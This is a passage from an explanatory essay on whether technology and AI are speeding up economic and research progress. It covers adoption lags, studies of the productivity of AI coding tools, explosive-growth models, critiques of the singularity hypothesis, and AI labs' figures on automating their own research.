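In a similar comparison between countries, published in 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. As with competitors' entry, the end of the data limits how long a delay can be measured for a recent technology. The personal computer dates from the 1970s, so no adoption recorded by 2003 could have taken more than about 30 years.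 In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they first used new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

Competitors and customers therefore seem to respond to a new product sooner than they did a century ago. Most of the evidence is about products from before the Web, so it supports a long, gradual speed-up rather than a sudden change in the 1990s.

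### Fewer new firms and less job turnover

In the United States, start-ups became less common and workers moved less often from shrinking firms to growing ones, whereas a more hectic economy should have more of both. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues traced the decline in census records that cover nearly all private employers. Around 1980, roughly 13 percent of firms were less than a year old, compared with about 8 percent in the early 2010s. Expanding and newly opened workplaces added jobs equal to about 19 percent of total employment each year in the late 1980s, but about 16 percent in the mid-2000s. Job losses at shrinking and closing workplaces fell as well.

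In the technology industry, by contrast, young firms became more important during the 1990s, when people were talking about Internet time, and less important after about 2000. People in Silicon Valley may have been right about what was happening around them and wrong only about how widely the change had spread and how long it would last.

Low turnover doesn't prove that technology has slowed down. In retailing, national chains replaced many small shops, which open and close more often, and the chains were quick to adopt computers. The labour force also grew more slowly, which left less room for new employers. Applications to start businesses jumped in 2020 and 2021, but many applications never lead to a firm with employees. Still, anyone who claims that the economy keeps speeding up has to explain why its firms and jobs changed less from year to year for three decades.

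### Twice as many code changes

AI coding tools have revived the idea of Internet time, and software companies keep detailed enough records to test it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

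The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect, but a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with further use. The typical change nearly doubled in length, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. In code projects begun before 2022, however, the gain was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

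AI probably didn't cause the entire increase. The preferred estimate from He and colleagues compares developers within the same month and puts the gain at 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods give an average gain of only 14 to 18 percent, which isn't clearly different from zero. However, these methods tend to underestimate an effect that grows over time.

Human review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality didn't drop suddenly, but it's too early to see problems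 that take a year or two to appear.

### Far more code, a few more releases

He and colleagues could not measure how much the additional code accomplished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work from lines of code to finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

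The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

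The figure for lines of code overstates the gain because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. But commits also rose far more than releases, by 180 percent compared with 30 percent. The releases figure leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because they could not publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025, especially on the App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

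The two studies differ on why the gains grow. He and colleagues link them to developers' accumulated experience, though they can't separate this from improvements in the AI models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code soon after its release. Their gains shrank and levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a better model came out. This suggests that better models matter more than practice. If so, output will keep rising as long as the models improve, without developers having to learn much more.

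### A faster step and a faster whole

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people have to do something with the AI's output at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage where code and human effort count equally, output would be

Y = (0.5·C⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

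C is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

| Code (C) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. To double output, the company has to double both inputs. Real software passes through several such stages, and each one reduces the gain from the stage before.

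Companies can ease this limit by changing how they work. The company that He and colleagues studied eased its shortage of reviewers by letting AI review more code. If those reviews are good enough, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to build, persuading customers to try it or learning whether it works for them. AI may speed up some of these steps too, but it doesn't give people more hours in the day to try new apps.

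The same arithmetic applies to the time a product takes. Suppose a new version takes 100 days, 30 of them for writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the version takes 73 days, so the company can release about 37 percent more versions a year. Another tenfold speedup in coding would save less than three more days. For technology to keep shortening the cycle, the new versions would also have to help shorten the other 70 days of work.

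## Could AI restart the feedback?

AI that only writes code doesn't speed up the other steps in making a product. The argument for a new acceleration is about AI that could do every step, including the research that leads to better AI. Scott Alexander argues that the acceleration stopped around 1960 because extra wealth no longer led to extra people. If AI could do research, extra wealth would lead to extra researchers again. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company can run as many copies of a working AI system as its computers allow.

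Erdil and Besiroglu examine in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) whether AI automation could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as rich countries do now. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous record, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Output growing 30 percent a year doubles every 2.6 years.

### Why full automation changes the arithmetic

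At present, investment can produce more machines but not more workers. If AI could do all human work, investment could produce both. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A·K^β

K is capital, which now includes the computers that do people's jobs, and A is technology. The exponent β (not the β in Henrich's model) measures how much output rises when capital grows and technology stands still. If β is 1, building a second copy of every factory, laboratory and computer doubles output. The economy also spends part of its output on research, with the same exponents φ and λ as in Jones's equation. Growth then keeps speeding up if

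λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

Doubling research spending eventually makes technology 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times better than it would otherwise have been. Taking λ as 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated a φ of about −2 for the American economy. The exponent is then about 1/3, so doubling research makes technology about 26 percent better. The table shows how output changes when both capital and research double.

| Who does the work | β | λ/(1−φ) + β | Output after both double |
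|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people, whose number stays fixed | 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.6 times as high |
| Machines can do everything | 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 times as high |

As long as people do most of the work, output rises by less than the investment that produced it, so each doubling is harder to fund. Once machines can do everything, output rises by more than the investment, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a β of only 0.68 would be enough for this acceleration. Their condition already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because the estimate of φ comes from the study that documented the problem.

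This loop needs a constant supply of new computers. Some people expect a faster one, in which AI improves its own software on the computers it already has. The condition then no longer includes capital and becomes φ + λ > 1, the threshold for a loop in which better technology means more researchers. The sum is −1, far too low, if φ is −2, but 1.8 if φ is 0.8, the value Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. So this faster loop depends on whether AI research is more like chip design or like the economy as a whole, which can't be determined from the long-run growth record.

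### What one slow task does

All of this assumes that AI can do every task. Suppose instead that AI does part of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace.

| Share of the work AI does | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit |

A tenfold speed-up wouldn't restart the loop. Suppose technology grows by 1 percent a year, φ is −2, and the number of human researchers stays fixed. AI that takes over 90 percent of their work could raise growth to 10 percent. But at that φ, each doubling of technology makes the same percentage gain eight times as hard. After 23 years, technology would have doubled and its growth would have fallen to 1.25 percent. To keep growth from fading, AI would have to go on taking over more of the remaining tenth.

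The slow task might be a clinical trial, a growing season or a decision that people don't want to delegate. In AI research it is often an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used records from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for limited computing power. They could do so easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models. In that second version, a huge staff of AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for computers. Ten years of data from four companies can't show which version is right.

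### How many AI workers could an economy afford?

Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument that requires no new ideas at all. Suppose that technology stands still once AI can do an average worker's job, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. They calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. To estimate the cost, they use a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done.

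The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that capital wears out slowly compared with growth of 30 percent, although their price for computing is based on a chip lasting three years. If computers lose a third of their value each year and other capital loses a twentieth, investing 20 percent of output gives growth of about 9 percent a year, not 30. That is still more than three times the current rate, and they cautiously assume that computers never get cheaper.

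In this version, the economy jumps to a higher growth rate and stays there, as in one of Hanson's eras. The remaining argument for explosive growth depends only on a quick transition. If automation raised output tenfold and growth then returned to normal, growth would average 26 percent a year over a ten-year transition, but only about 5 percent over a fifty-year one.

Against these arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries kept up restrictions together for a long time while AI became cheaper to train. Other objections are that:

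- some input that investment can't multiply, such as land, will run short;
- automation will be slow;
- developers will struggle to make AI do what they want;
- people will prefer goods and services that other people provide.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics often don't specify how much growth their objections rule out. For instance, a physical limit at a hundred times current output would allow more than 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

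They also consider the objection that earlier technological revolutions didn't make growth accelerate. Computers, for example, raised American productivity growth for only about ten years. But computers took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, so their history is a better guide to partial automation than to AI that can do everything.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They think nobody should be very confident, because the models have never been tested on such a heavily automated economy. In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs, not research. On that view, the supply of AI workers matters more than the feedback loop through ideas.

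### Would the acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes a bolder claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than any human. He sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

Thorstad's main point is that growth has to stay fast, not just start fast, while intelligence increases perhaps a thousandfold. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks a claim that strong needs extraordinary evidence. He compares it with von Foerster's population formula, which also extrapolated from a period of rapid growth that was about to end.

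He expects AI research to slow down for the same reason other research has. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on farm research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

Progress can still accelerate as problems get harder if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Full automation would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for how fast it must grow, even with Bloom and colleagues' discouraging figures. Thorstad himself says his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. The comparison with population is also imperfect. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and a company that profits from AI workers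 has no similar reason to want fewer of them.

But the company could still run out of chips, electricity or customers, so this answers only part of Thorstad's case. If the condition holds, growth would speed up for as long as β and φ stayed the same, but that is no reason to think they would stay the same through a thousandfold increase. Thorstad would still be right if output grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, which is explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense, and then levelled off.

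### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the company's use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-August, agents in the research department ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The figures count running time, and an agent may do much more or less in an hour than a person does.

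Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more direct figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results are uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

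A doubling in seven months is rapid, but these figures measure how often agents succeed at tasks researchers chose to give them, not how much sooner OpenAI finds a better model. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still decided what to research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agents, because researchers will spend more of their time on whatever is hardest to automate.

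Computing power may be one of those limits. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but it had also acquired far more computing power. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra model that month, work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power within a week. That suggests OpenAI had more useful experiments than its computers could run.

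Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly sped up the research process as a whole. According to the news site Decrypt, AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

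A month later, the lab's chief seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker sense than AI that improves itself without them. It also links this help to more frequent releases, but a company can release products more often without improving them faster, as browser makers did.

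Both statements could be true even without the difference in wording. In Jones's model, research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. AI may now provide much of that growth. If so, progress would slow without AI, even though the rate of progress hasn't risen. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, because nobody can observe that directly.

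An outside measure also shows steady progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. It finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. The score has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for older kinds of model. So a new method brought faster progress, but the pace hasn't risen further, even though AI's share of the research work has grown a lot. As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index could hide exponential growth on another scale. It is still evidence against a strong feedback loop, because the index showed steady progress before, and progress that fed on itself should have made the line curve upwards.

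### Do scientists discover more with AI?

Most research is not about AI, and scientists in other fields can't run their experiments on a computer alone. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If a scientist with a 50-hour week spent the saved time on more of the same work, they would get about 16 percent more done. That is a useful gain, but it would offset only about three years of decline if research productivity keeps falling by 5 percent a year. Progress would accelerate only if the hours saved kept growing.

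About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. Weitzman's model of invention would predict this shift, because people in the model have more ideas than they can develop.

A growing backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down, though. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 100 hypotheses a year and test 80, and now produces 160 and tests 100. Its backlog grows by 60 a year instead of 20, but it also tests 25 percent more hypotheses. The survey recorded scientists' impressions and didn't count discoveries, so it can't show whether most of the scientists are in this position.

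Records of what scientists ask AI to do point to similar limits. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. After about a third of requests, scientists asked for the answer to be explained, checked or revised. 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

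### How much does history add to the argument?

Erdil and Besiroglu cite history as evidence for their growth model. They point out that the model predicts three things about the past:

- growth should have accelerated while technology limited the size of the population;
- it should have stopped accelerating when population growth slowed;
- its long-run rate should never have been much higher than the fastest population growth, or about 3 percent a year.

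History fits these predictions only loosely. Data from before 1700 are too poor to show whether growth accelerated continuously, and growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers was rising quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that culture and institutions mattered too, but treat them as corrections to the model.

Even a model that fit the historical data perfectly couldn't test the most important premise, that someone will build machines that can do all of a researcher's work, because no earlier society had such machines. Someone can believe that people and ideas sped each other up for thousands of years and still expect AI to stall because experiments take time.

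Garfinkel may be right that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition and not the result of a long-running loop, but full automation could still bring explosive growth. That prediction depends mainly on whether investment can produce workers. The version of the argument with AI workers and no new ideas doesn't rely on the historical loop.

History is more useful for estimating how quickly ideas get harder to find, but every estimate so far comes from research that people did. If AI systems search for ideas differently, for instance by trying far more combinations, φ or λ could change.
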